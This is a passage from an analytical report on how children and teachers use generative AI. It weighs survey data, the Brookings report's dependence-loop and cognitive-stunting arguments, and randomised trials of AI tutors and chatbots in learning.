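| United Kingdom | 13–18 | Has used generative AI | 67% | 2025 |
| United States | 13–17 | Has used generative AI in personal life | 91% | 2025 |

The figure is 58% for both Argentina and Taiwan, but Argentina's includes children who have used ChatGPT only once, while Taiwan's includes only students who use AI every week. Weekly use in Argentina is presumably lower than 58%, and the share of Taiwanese students who have ever tried AI is presumably higher, but these figures don't show by how much.

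One American survey gives some idea of how much the figures in Brookings' table could depend on the way use is measured. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, questioned teenagers in autumn 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% said they used chatbots and about three in ten said they did so daily. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* gives 48% for use several times a week or more.

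Pew's 64% is also far below the table's 91% for Americans of the same ages in the same year. "Generative AI" covers more than chatbots, which may explain part of the gap, and differences between the samples may explain the rest. Brookings lists nine sources under the table, including a mobile-phone company, but doesn't say which sources cover which countries.

The table includes no African or low-income countries. In India, the Central Square Foundation, an education nonprofit, drew a random sample of 12,500 children from ten states between July 2025 and January 2026. EducationWorld reports that 35% of school students who use educational technology used generative AI for learning. The share among all Indian children is probably lower, since many use no educational technology.

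### Schoolwork in the United States

Four national surveys bring the American figures up to May 2026. Pew ran one, and the research institute RAND ran another, which Schwartz and Diliberti (2026) describe in *More Students Use AI for Homework*. Common Sense Media ran the other two, first a survey of children that it calls a census (2026) and then a survey on schoolwork, *Teens in the AI Era* (2026).

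| Dates | Survey | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | Pew | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Has ever used a chatbot for help with schoolwork | 54% |
| December 2025 | RAND | 1,214 aged 12–29 | Uses AI for homework | 46% of middle-school and 60% of high-school students |
| March 2026 | Common Sense Media's "census" | 1,204 aged 9–17 | Uses or interacts with AI for any purpose | 86% |
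| April–May 2026 | Common Sense Media's schoolwork survey | 1,017 aged 13–17 | Uses AI tools for schoolwork, in class or at home | 70% |

Pew's and RAND's figures are similar. The 86% is higher partly because it covers use for any purpose and partly because "interact with" includes the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. The difference between Pew's 54% and Common Sense Media's 70% the following spring does not prove that use grew by 16 points, because Common Sense Media also counted writing assistants such as Grammarly.

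The best evidence of growth comes from RAND, which surveyed its youth panel several times in 2025. Between May and December, the share of students using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 60% in high school, according to *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026). Pew's figures appear to show even faster growth, from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024 and 54% in 2025, but its earlier surveys asked only about ChatGPT, according to *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (The Star, 2026).

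Other surveys give much higher rates. At the end of the 2024–25 school year, 84% of high-school students told the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, that they used generative AI for schoolwork. Vilcarino cites a Center for Democracy and Technology finding that 86% of students used AI "at some level" that school year. RAND's figure for homework in May 2025 was 49%. Schoolwork is a wider category than homework, but the 35-point gap between the College Board and RAND figures probably also reflects how the organisations found their respondents. The surveys support the claim that most American teenagers now use AI for school, but they differ too much to give a precise percentage.

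In Pew's survey, 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some, 23% did a little and 45% did none.

Private use of AI is about as common among children as use for schoolwork. Of the teenagers Pew surveyed, 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 47% for fun, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Among the AI users in Common Sense Media's census, who were as young as nine, 89% used it for entertainment and 85% for schoolwork, according to *The New Homework Helper, Counselor And Friend?* (Hews, 2026). A school that controls AI only in its classrooms therefore does not reach much of what Brookings means by children's AI use.

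### Answers or explanations

Whether AI harms students' thinking, as the Brookings report warns, depends on what they ask it for. RAND found that high-school students most often used AI to brainstorm and to get better explanations of assignments (37%), while middle-school students most often looked up facts (32%). Pew found that 43% of teenagers had used a chatbot for help with a maths problem, which could mean getting an explanation or copying a solution.

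Common Sense Media separated the two. It asked teenagers who used AI for schoolwork to select all the ways they did so:

| Getting an answer | Share | Getting help without an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the answer using own knowledge | 35% | Generates ideas or finds a way to start | 45% |
| Rewrites it to sound like own work | 31% | Checks a finished answer | 43% |
| Uses it as it is | 25% | Gets feedback on own answer | 40% |
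| At least one of these | 63% | At least one of these | 77% |

The two totals add up to 140%, so at least 40% of these students did both, and the group can't be divided into those who cheat and those who study. 70% of teenagers used AI for schoolwork, and 25% of those users sometimes handed in an answer unchanged, which is about one in six of all teenagers (0.70 × 0.25 ≈ 0.18). Some may not have admitted it, though fewer than half of RAND's respondents considered getting homework answers from AI to be cheating.

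In Pew's survey, 59% of teenagers said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. This doesn't contradict the one-in-six figure, because one notorious cheat can shape teenagers' impression of a whole year group.

Whether students use AI for answers or for help is also a poor guide to whether it harms them. Common Sense Media counts brainstorming as help, but Heather Schwartz of RAND told Prothero that she worries about students no longer having to struggle with a blank page. And a student who gets a full solution may learn from it by working out why it is right.

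The share of students who turn to AI first depends heavily on what a survey asks. When Common Sense Media asked teenagers what they usually do first when stuck on schoolwork, 10% chose an AI tool. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports that in Common Sense Media's census, nearly a quarter of children said they would go to a chatbot before a trusted adult. A student who tries a problem alone, then asks ChatGPT, and then asks a teacher would count in the second figure but not the first.

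Common Sense Media's results fit Brookings' view that wide use is the norm. Among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 68% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and 14% used AI tutors. School controls are easy to avoid. 44% had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device. But the survey doesn't show how much of the general-purpose use was directed by a teacher, so the 68% doesn't measure wide use.

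### What students believe about their learning

Two thirds of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork told Common Sense Media that it helped them understand the work, not just finish it faster. But 39% felt they were missing out on learning, and 38% said they came up with fewer ideas of their own. In RAND's surveys, the share of students concerned that AI was harming their critical thinking rose between February and December from 48% to 68% in middle school and from 55% to 65% in high school. These figures are clearly shares of students, unlike Brookings' 65%.

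These surveys show that such beliefs are common and that worry is growing, but they don't show whether the students are right. A clear explanation can make a student feel she understands something she could not reproduce in an exam. Schwartz told Prothero that thinking AI harms you "isn't proof" that it does.

Adding a test to the survey would give only a correlation, because AI users and non-users already differ. RAND found heavier use among students who weren't worried about AI's effect on their thinking and whose schools allowed it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) notes that self-report surveys show little change in how students learn, but its own study found that AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned.

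### The summer fall in ChatGPT use

Brookings also points to a summer drop in ChatGPT use, evidence that comes from usage records and so doesn't depend on people's memories. Futurism reported figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' AI models. It measures traffic in tokens, pieces of text about four characters long. Traffic to OpenAI's models averaged 79.6 billion tokens a day in May 2025 and 36.7 billion in June, a fall of 54%. Traffic also dipped at weekends. By September 18 it was back to 78.3 billion, according to TechRadar.

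The pattern suggests that students account for much of ChatGPT's traffic, but OpenRouter is a weak source for that claim. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) describes its customers as developers who build software on top of the models, so a pupil who opens the ChatGPT app doesn't appear in its data. Office work would also produce weekend dips. The dates match the school calendar only loosely, because many American universities finish before the May 27 peak and some school districts teach until late June. One large customer switching to another company's model could also cause a sudden fall.

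OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) offers more direct evidence from the company's own records. It reports that American prompts about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week in term time and climb on Sunday evenings. In summer they fall by roughly 60% but stay above 180 million a week. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it identified these prompts, and it has an interest in presenting ChatGPT as a study aid.

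Even a perfectly measured fall in messages would not show how many children use AI, or whether they use it to copy or to study. The messages may come from university students or adults on evening courses as well as children, and one pupil can send thirty about a single worksheet. Requests for answers and requests for explanations would both drop when teachers stop setting work.

### Teachers' use

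The share of American teachers using AI nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Langreo (2026), in *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*, reports that 34% used it at least a little in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The polling company Gallup found nearly the same rate in spring 2025, when it surveyed 2,232 public-school teachers from a nationally representative panel. In its report, *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), 60% had used an AI tool for their work that school year, but only 32% used AI at least weekly.

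As with students, other surveys find higher use among teachers. Vilcarino cites the Center for Democracy and Technology's figure of 85% for 2024–25. The figure in THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) comes from a poll of 11,500 educators by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, whose users may be unusually interested in ready-made help. The 80% includes 22% who had tried AI only once or twice.

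In the United Kingdom, most teachers used AI weekly by autumn 2025 and 12% had never used it, according to *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026). They used it mainly away from pupils, for lesson planning (54%) and quizzes (50%), and only 11% used it while teaching.

The highest rate of AI use is in Brookings' survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India, in which only 3%, or about nine people, said they did not use AI. As fitzyhistory quotes the report, 27% were beginning to explore AI, 37% were trying a few things and 34% were regularly integrating it into their practice. Another 24% created specific AI activities and 17% trained or supported colleagues. The categories overlap, so they can't be added up to give the share of committed users. Brookings also found that 78% of responses described using AI mainly for productivity, such as writing emails to parents.

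fitzyhistory was surprised by the 3% and wondered whether teachers had caught up with students in a year. The sample is a likelier explanation. If half of the 303 were American and resembled the teachers in Gallup's survey, 40% of whom had not used AI, non-users would make up 20% of the total even if every Indian teacher used it. Use may have grown since Gallup's survey, but probably not enough to close that gap. Teachers who already use AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, and those in touch with Brookings may be more interested than most.

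### How much time AI saves teachers

Gallup is also the source of a much-repeated figure, that AI saves teachers nearly six hours a week. For each task on which they used AI at least monthly, teachers said whether it saved time, added time or made no difference, then estimated the hours to the nearest half hour. Gallup removed the most extreme answers and added up six tasks, including making worksheets, grading and administration. Weekly users saved 5.9 hours on average. Over a school year, Gallup turned this into about six working weeks:

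5.9 hours × 37.4 weeks ≈ 221 hours

221 hours ÷ 37.5 hours a week ≈ 5.9 weeks

This saving applies only to the third of teachers who use AI weekly, though according to Michigan Public, the Brookings report applies it to teachers "who use AI". Monthly users estimated that they saved 2.9 hours. Averaged over all teachers, the saving was 2.3 hours in schools with an AI policy and 1.7 in schools without one.

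A randomised trial in England found a smaller saving. Teachers who used ChatGPT to prepare lessons spent 31% less time planning than those who did not, and fitzyhistory reports that quality did not suffer. At that rate, a teacher who plans for three hours a week would save about 56 minutes. To save 5.9 hours, she would have to plan for about 19 hours a week, more than a third of the 50 hours that American teachers say they work.

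The two results are compatible because they cover different work. Gallup's total excluded general lesson preparation, to avoid double counting, and included grading and paperwork, which the trial's planning figure does not cover. Gallup's weekly users had also chosen AI, presumably because it suited them, whereas the trial assigned teachers to use it at random.

The two studies also differ in method. Gallup's teachers had to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI, while the trial had a comparison group that did the work without it. Rounding may also have inflated Gallup's estimates. A teacher who saves 20 minutes on each of six tasks saves two hours, but if she rounds each saving to half an hour, she reports three. Savings under 15 minutes should round down to zero, but a teacher who has just said that AI saves her time may be reluctant to enter zero. The trial is better evidence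 that AI causes a saving, though only for planning. Gallup's figure is better read as what enthusiastic users believe they save across their whole job.

Brookings counts the time AI saves teachers as a benefit to children because teachers can spend it on them. Gallup's evidence for this is teachers' comments. Some said they gave more meaningful feedback or made lessons more engaging, and another was glad not to stay late after work. Leaving on time may help keep good teachers in the profession, which Brookings also lists as a benefit, but the comments don't show how much of the saved time teachers spent on pupils.

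## The argument that harm to development outweighs gains in learning

The Brookings report questions whether benefits such as saving teachers time, however large, can make up for damage to a child's ability to learn. It offers a theory of how the damage happens and an argument for giving it more weight than the benefits. Even if the theory is correct, the risks do not necessarily outweigh the benefits.

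### The dependence loop

The theory runs as follows:

1. Children acquire skills by making an effort, such as working out what the evidence shows before they write an essay.
2. A chatbot can make that effort for them.
3. Schools grade the finished work, so a student who skips the effort often gets a better mark.
4. The mark and the saved time encourage her to use the chatbot again.
5. She practises less, finds the next assignment harder to do alone and depends on the chatbot more.

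A hypothetical fifteen-year-old, Lena, has four history essays to write in a year. She writes the first alone. It takes six hours, much of it spent deciding which facts support her view, and she gets a C. For the second, she asks a chatbot for an argument and an outline, fills in the paragraphs and gets a B after three hours. The chatbot writes all of the third, and she spends forty minutes changing words and gets an A. Her teacher sets the fourth assuming that everyone in the class has built an argument three times, but Lena has done it only once. She has more reason to use the chatbot than she had in the autumn, because writing alone would now take her longer than a classmate who did the practice, and she would probably not get an A.

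Winthrop's Brookings article on stunting quotes the report's description of this as a "positive feedback loop", meaning a process that strengthens itself. The report presents the sequence as what the study's participants believed, not as a measured result.

Lena would go back to the chatbot for the good grades even if she had lost no skill. So evidence that students use AI more after it earns them an A supports the fourth step, but it doesn't show that they were harmed, because the harm comes only from lost practice.

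A process that strengthens itself need not run to the extreme, either. Suppose that each assignment a student hands over to AI leads her to hand over *g* more later. One such assignment then leads to this many in total:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

If *g* is 0.5, the total is two and the habit levels off. If *g* is 1 or more, the total grows until AI does everything. Researchers can't determine *g* from interviews. About three years after ChatGPT's release, only 10% of the teenagers in Pew's survey did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Most were therefore far from having AI do everything, though some may have been moving toward it.

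Students can also enter the loop without wanting a shortcut. Winthrop told the Center for Humane Technology about a first-year student at an Ivy League university who was proud of earning a C without AI while her classmates used it and got A's. The student wanted to go to graduate school, so she wasn't sure how much longer she could avoid using AI. In *We're Raising the First AI Generation. They're Pushing Back*, Winthrop repeats the story of a high-school student who didn't use AI. Her classmates did, so their teacher thought the class understood the material and sped up. The student then felt she had to use AI to catch up.

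Changing the software can probably weaken the loop. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that *metacognitive* feedback, which prompts people to think about their own thinking, reduces offloading to AI assistants.

### Why the authors treat children and adults differently

Adults offload work to AI too, but the Brookings report treats this as less of a concern. In a passage that fitzyhistory quotes, it argues that professionals use ChatGPT to speed up work they often already know how to do, while students "are not mini-professionals". A solicitor who has drafted hundreds of letters can tell whether the chatbot's letter is any good, but a pupil who has never built an argument can't judge the one she is handing in. According to Piedmont Exedra, the report calls AI a "cognitive partner" for adults and a surrogate for most young people.

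The solicitor may still get rusty, which researchers call deskilling. *Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI* (2026) separates deskilling from "skill skipping", in which a child never acquires the skill because she gets the answer without learning the material. Calculators illustrate the difference because, according to *Brainrot* (2026), they do little or no harm to the abilities of adults who already know the mathematics.

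Age is only a rough guide to who has a skill. A forty-year-old learning Spanish is a beginner, and a twelve-year-old who knows her multiplication tables loses little by using a calculator for a long sum. Some students told Winthrop that they use AI only when they already know the material, much as a careful adult would, though they may overestimate what they know. If the danger comes from lacking the skill, schools should base their rules on the task rather than the student's age.

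The Brookings report also makes a claim about age, which is that children's brains are going through "neural pruning and strengthening" that depends on repeated effort. If a skill has to develop during such a period, a child who misses it may never fully catch up. Otherwise, someone who starts as an adult has lost only time. But the fact that young brains are developing doesn't establish that essay writing or algebra has such a deadline, and adults who missed school do learn to read.

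The developmental psychologist Bjorklund (2026) raises a different concern in *Is Evolutionary Educational Psychology Relevant in the Age of AI?*, following the theory that children learn to understand people and objects largely through play, exploration and imitation. Literacy, numeracy and scientific reasoning are recent cultural inventions. A child who lets a chatbot write her essays will still learn to read a friend's mood on the playground, but she is unlikely to learn to weigh historical evidence there, and she may not practise it at all if she doesn't do so at school.

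### Passenger mode

Some students have more reason than others to take the shortcut. Before the AI study, Winthrop researched disengaged teenagers with the journalist Jenny Anderson for their book *The Disengaged Teen*. The book describes four modes of engagement, which After Babel's *AI Can't Fix Student Engagement* summarises. Students in passenger mode do the bare minimum, though some still get straight A's. In achiever mode they chase every grade and fear failure, in resister mode they avoid or disrupt lessons, and in explorer mode they pursue questions out of curiosity. A student can be in different modes in different subjects, such as passenger mode in chemistry and explorer mode in drama.

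The Brookings report, as quoted in Fortune, says students in "passenger mode" attend school but have "effectively dropped out of learning". Winthrop expects little from the "study modes" that AI companies have added to their chatbots, because a student who just wants to finish her homework will take the fastest route. She compares study modes to broccoli because few students will choose them when the ordinary chatbot gives them the answer. A student in achiever mode may also take the answer to get the grade, while an explorer has the least reason to because she wants to work the problem out.

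In a tip sheet for parents, Brookings (2026) adds that overuse of AI can push children into passenger mode, or coasting, because they miss the satisfaction of figuring things out. If coasting and AI use each lead to the other, a survey that finds heavy users disengaged can't show how large either effect is.

Many students were already passengers before chatbots. Winthrop told PBS that 75% of third-graders say they love school, compared with 25% of tenth-graders. After Babel cites US census figures showing that about one student in three is highly engaged, a share that has barely changed in a decade. If AI were already turning many children into passengers, that share should have begun to fall after 2022. Its stability is mild evidence against a large effect so far, although a national average could hide a fall among the heaviest users.

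### From cognitive decline to cognitive stunting

The report used the term "cognitive decline". Winthrop first argued publicly for the term "cognitive stunting" at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the month the report came out. Her Brookings article followed in May. She points out that "decline" usually refers to the loss of function in old age, while children are still developing.

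The new term changes what researchers have to look for. They can find a decline by comparing a person with her earlier self, but a stunted child may improve every year and still fall behind what she would have achieved, so researchers need to know how fast she should have developed. American pediatricians have compared children's height and weight with norms for their age since 1977, and they treat slow growth as a reason to investigate, not as a diagnosis. Winthrop wants Congress to hold hearings or commission studies on whether something similar is feasible for thinking.

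She names three existing programmes that might help, but each leaves a gap:

- The NIH Toolbox, a set of tests from the US National Institutes of Health, has age norms from 7 to over 85. Its cognitive tests are short exercises in such things as memory, attention and vocabulary. A student could do well on all of them and still be unable to build an argument.
- The milestones published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stop at age five, before most children write anything longer than a sentence.
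- The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study follows more than 10,000 young people. It recruited them at nine or ten, between 2016 and 2018, so it has results for the same children from before ChatGPT. But they were already teenagers when ChatGPT came out, so they can't show what happens to a child who starts using it at seven.

A valid measure would have to test the skills in question, such as reading a hard text or judging evidence, without AI. Children would have to be tested repeatedly, because a single low score may reflect a child's starting point. Researchers would also need good records of what each child used AI for, since hours of use alone don't distinguish quizzing oneself from copying.

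The norms would have to stay fixed as well. The World Health Organization counts a child as stunted if her height is more than two standard deviations below the median for her age, which is true of about 2.3% of children in a healthy population. Suppose that AI lowered every child's reasoning score by 0.3 standard deviations. On the old norms, the share below the line would nearly double:

share below −2 before the change ≈ 2.3%

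share below −2 after the change = share below −1.7 on the original curve ≈ 4.5%

If the test's publisher then updated the norms using the new children's scores, the share would return to 2.3% and the chart would no longer show the harm.

Even a baseline from just before ChatGPT might not represent healthy growth. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, the neuroscientist Horvath stated that literacy, numeracy, attention and reasoning had stalled or declined across much of the developed world over two decades. Chatbots can't have caused this trend for most of that period. Winthrop herself lists social media, lack of sleep and lack of exercise as other possible causes of stunting. A chart would therefore show slow growth but not its cause, and researchers would still need comparison groups to find out whether AI was responsible.

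Downes (2026), in *Cognitive Stunting*, doubts that any chart could track healthy cognitive growth the way height charts track physical growth, because each new technology changes the kind of cognitive growth we want. He was responding to the writer Tim Green, who warned that without a measure we won't learn what AI did to children until they have grown up. Downes has a point about skills such as mental long division, which many adults no longer miss. His point is weaker for the ability to understand a written argument, which people need to use a chatbot well.

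In *We're Raising the First AI Generation. They're Pushing Back*, Winthrop says that "we're already seeing cognitive stunting". This claim is premature, because she herself calls for a definition and a measure of it. She has heard many accounts consistent with stunting, but nobody can yet distinguish it from a temporary setback.

### Weighing harms against benefits

Brookings bases its verdict on the claim that the risks "undermine children's foundational development" and "may prevent the benefits from being realized". Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

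1. To gain from AI, a child needs certain capacities, such as working independently, judging an answer and accepting criticism.
2. She develops these capacities through effort and through her relationships with other people.
3. Wide use of AI removes much of the effort and weakens some of the relationships.
4. Most of children's AI use is now wide.
5. Therefore AI, as most children use it, damages capacities on which its benefits depend.
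6. Damage of this kind matters more than the benefits.
7. Therefore the risks of AI currently overshadow its benefits.

The conclusion follows only with the claim that such damage matters more than the benefits, and that claim isn't true in general. It depends on the size of the damage. Suppose that AI raises what a student can achieve by 20% but that relying on it has cost her 10% of her underlying ability. Because the gain depends on the ability, we multiply:

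1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08

With AI, she is still 8% better off than if she had never used it. Adding the gain and the loss would have given 10%, so it makes little difference here that the benefit depends on her ability. If she has lost 25% of her ability, she is 10% worse off even with AI (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90). She breaks even if she has lost one sixth.

The argument might still hold for either of two reasons. First, the benefit of AI might collapse once a student's ability falls below some level. A student who can't follow an explanation gains nothing from having it rephrased, and one who knows too little history can't spot a date that a chatbot invented. Second, we might care mainly about what a student can do alone, in which case AI's help wouldn't make up for a 10% loss in ability. The report's broad view of education supports the second reason, though an employer who lets every worker use AI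 may disagree.

Some of the benefits do not depend on the child's capacities. A teacher can save an hour on paperwork whether or not her pupils can concentrate. Software that reads a chapter aloud helps a dyslexic boy even if he has trouble starting his homework.

The children who benefit from narrow use can also be different from those put at risk by wide use. A dyslexic boy who uses only the reading software doesn't lose practice because a classmate copies her essays from a chatbot. Even when one child does both, taking away the narrow tool wouldn't undo the harm from the chatbot on her phone. The verdict is therefore a reason to restrict wide use, but little reason for a school to reject a well-designed tool.

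The harm also depends on how much children use AI. Nearly half the teenagers in Pew's survey do no schoolwork with a chatbot, so they can't have lost much practice to one, and for those who do a little, the loss may be trivial. The cognitive part of the argument is most convincing for the tenth who do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot. A large harm to a tenth of children could still outweigh small gains for everyone else, but we would need to know how large the harm is.

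Young children have the most to lose under this theory, because they have the fewest skills and all their later learning builds on the early ones. A six-year-old who doesn't learn to read fluently will struggle in every subject, while a seventeen-year-old who skips an essay on the causes of a war misses one topic and some practice. But older students are more exposed to AI, since RAND found that using it for homework is more common in high school than in middle school.

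Whether the harm can be reversed may matter most. A student who leaned on AI for a year might catch up with a term of extra work, or she might never catch up. Brookings calls the damage "fixable", but stunting in the physical sense often has lasting effects. These descriptions are compatible if "fixable" means that schools and companies can change course in time for the next class of children, but not if it means that the children already affected will recover.

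### Objections and replies

Winthrop grants that people have always handed mental work to tools. She notes that she buys her food in a shop, although her distant ancestors were surely better at foraging, and that writing freed knowledge from the limits of memory. Calculators alarmed some teachers but did not ruin mathematics. She told the Center for Humane Technology that comparing generative AI to calculators makes her head "explode", because a calculator took over arithmetic but not English homework, coding or music. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) contrasts earlier tools, which mostly handled narrow, low-level tasks, with generative AI, which also takes over synthesis, reasoning and planning. Someone using a calculator must still know whether to multiply or divide, but in Dawn's *‘Writing is thinking’*, an academic worries that students can paste an essay question into ChatGPT knowing nothing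 about the subject.

This reply shows that AI could do more damage than calculators, but not that it does. The history of calculators also partly supports the case for AI. Schools kept teaching arithmetic first and let pupils use calculators afterwards, and that order seems to have prevented most of the harm. Winthrop draws the same lesson when she writes that children "must learn to think before they learn to prompt".

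Another objection is that tools free people to do harder work. Education Futures' *Is AI making us cognitively lazy?* accepts that people who navigate by GPS remember routes less well, but denies that technology has caused any broad decline in intelligence or memory. Students who save their notes, for example, free their attention for new material and often learn the next topic better. Winthrop herself gives the example of a middle school in Hawaii where pupils measure sea levels outdoors and then use an AI application for more advanced analysis than they could otherwise do.

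The pupils in Hawaii had a harder task waiting for them. A student in passenger mode may instead spend the saved hour with her friends, which doesn't teach her history. Even when students are given a harder task, they may not take it up. *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook* (2026) cites a study by Radtke and Rummel in which novice writers received texts written by AI. They could have put all their effort into revising, but they often made only superficial changes and worked less hard than on their own drafts. The objection is right that tools can free time for harder work, but someone has to plan how students will use that time.

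Restricting AI can also harm children. In Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), campaigners asked for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI from preschool to the end of high school. Taken literally, that would prevent a ten-year-old who has just arrived in the country from using AI at school to simplify a science text until she was fifteen. She can't get those years back, so a pause could do irreversible harm, as AI use could. A pause in schools also wouldn't stop children using chatbots at home. Its defenders can answer that school laptops give children hours of extra access, and that companies should show a product helps before children depend on it. Brookings doesn't recommend such a pause. Winthrop wants to end wide use by under-18s and keep narrow use, which would avoid much of the harm of a pause if schools can separate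 the two.

Perhaps schools are at fault. If Lena's teacher had graded an argument that she made aloud in class, the chatbot's essay would have earned her no credit. The Brookings report largely agrees. In a passage that fitzyhistory quotes, it says that many of the harms "originate largely from" laying AI over school structures that have barely changed since the late nineteenth century. But an article from the public broadcaster KQED calls it "wishful thinking" to expect redesigned assignments to solve the problem, because real learning is hard and people take shortcuts.

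Both can be right, since the loop needs a tool that does the work and a school that rewards the result, and changing either would weaken it. But the concession limits the report's verdict, which applies to AI in schools that grade finished work, not in every possible school.

### What would count against the theory

The theory has consequences that researchers can test:

| If the theory is right | Evidence against it |
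|---|---|
| Students who practise with a chatbot that gives answers later do worse without it than students who practised alone | They do as well or better |
| Beginners lose more than people who already have the skill | Both lose equally, or experienced people lose more |
| A tool that gives hints does less damage than one that gives answers | Both do the same damage |
| Students use AI less when their grades depend on work done without it | Grading makes no difference to use |
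| The gap in skill widens as use continues | The gap stays the same or closes |

Some evidence already supports the first of these. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD research review. Several studies in that review found that people did better on tasks with generative AI, but once they lost access, they had no advantage and sometimes did worse.

A lower score after practice with AI would not by itself show that a pupil's development had been stunted. If a pupil who used a chatbot for algebra is now worse at algebra, she has in effect missed some lessons, as she might have through illness. "Foundational" harm should last, and it should also affect work she didn't hand over, such as her ability to concentrate on a difficult history text. If a few weeks of ordinary teaching close the gap, the harm is better described as a delay.

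Researchers could also directly test the argument that the harms outweigh the gains. They could randomly assign some students to practise with an answer-giving chatbot for a term and others to practise without one, then give everyone the same well-designed AI tutor. Brookings' reasoning implies that the chatbot group should gain less from the tutor. If both groups gained equally, the chatbot group might still have lost some practice, but the chatbot would not have prevented them from benefiting from AI.

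## Randomised trials of AI in learning

Testing Brookings' theory that children lose skills by handing work to a chatbot requires trials, and few existed when the report came out. Stanford's March review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found 20 causal papers among more than 800, and none of the 20 tested a tool that students in American schools used themselves.

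In their November 2026 update, Walker and colleagues counted 42 strong studies of student tools, up from 14. Five of the new studies involved American schoolchildren, and only two of those assigned children at random, one with 58 participants and the other with nearly 7,000.

Stanford's collection consists mainly of preprints, which other experts have not yet reviewed. A language model screens the studies first and can exclude a good one before a person reads it. Google's charitable arm helped pay for the update, which includes a favourable trial of a Google product.

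### How marks can rise while learning falls

The trial closest to Brookings' worry took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they came from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 and had four 90-minute maths sessions. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes the help that each group had while practising:

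- GPT Base was an ordinary chat interface, much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4 model.
- GPT Tutor looked similar, but teachers had contributed to its instructions, and it gave hints instead of answers.
- The control group had textbooks and other traditional resources, with no AI.

Everyone then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

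| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with control | Test score without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Imagine that the practice sheet and the test each have 25 questions of equal difficulty, and that a typical control student gets 10 right on both. A typical GPT Base student would then get these scores:

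practice with the chatbot = 10 × 1.48 = 14.8

test without it = 10 × 0.83 = 8.3

She can answer 8.3 questions alone, so the chatbot accounts for the other 6.5 correct answers on her practice sheet. Her own ability is 1.7 answers below the control student's, but the chatbot more than covers the loss:

rise in practice score = 6.5 − 1.7 = 4.8

Her teacher would see better work and have no reason to suspect a problem until the test. But high practice marks don't prove harm either. A typical GPT Tutor student would get 22.7 practice questions right and 10 on the test. Even more of her practice score would come from help, yet she would learn as much as the control student.

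*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, as the paper was titled when it first circulated, concludes that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch". The results fit two predictions of the dependence theory, that practising with a chatbot that gives answers leaves students worse off without it and that a tool that gives hints does less damage. But the study covered only one school and one model from 2023, and the sessions took place in class. Students might rely on the chatbot more when unsupervised at home.

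GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but its users learned no more than students with textbooks. They may have lost interest when they realised it would not give them answers. Given their excellent practice scores, the hints may also have spared them some of the thinking.

Students may also learn less because AI lets them stop sooner. Walker and colleagues summarise a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for those with traditional resources. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group understood the concepts less well. The trial didn't test whether the ChatGPT group would have done as well as the others if they had also spent 5.8 hours.

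### Early trials that found gains

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarises several trials in which students learned more with AI. In the best known of these, Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons each, in random order. One was a well-designed active-learning class, and the other used an AI tutor made for the course. Students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson.

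The comparison was demanding because the alternative was good teaching. However, students took the test immediately after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show what they remembered later. Harvard students are also unusually good at learning on their own.

Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp, in eleven Ghanaian schools. Pupils who used it in two school sessions a week improved by about 0.36 standard deviations more than the others.

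The World Bank ran an after-school programme in Nigeria with 759 secondary students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned students to practise English with a chatbot or to a control group without AI, then tested them unassisted. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) cites the programme as evidence that well-designed AI can support students effectively. But an after-school programme also adds hours of English, so some of the benefit would come from the extra practice unless the control group had the same extra hours.

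### Whether students use the tutor

The longest trial in American schools tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the online-learning nonprofit Khan Academy. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Oreopoulos and Low followed its use in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years, from 2024 to 2026.

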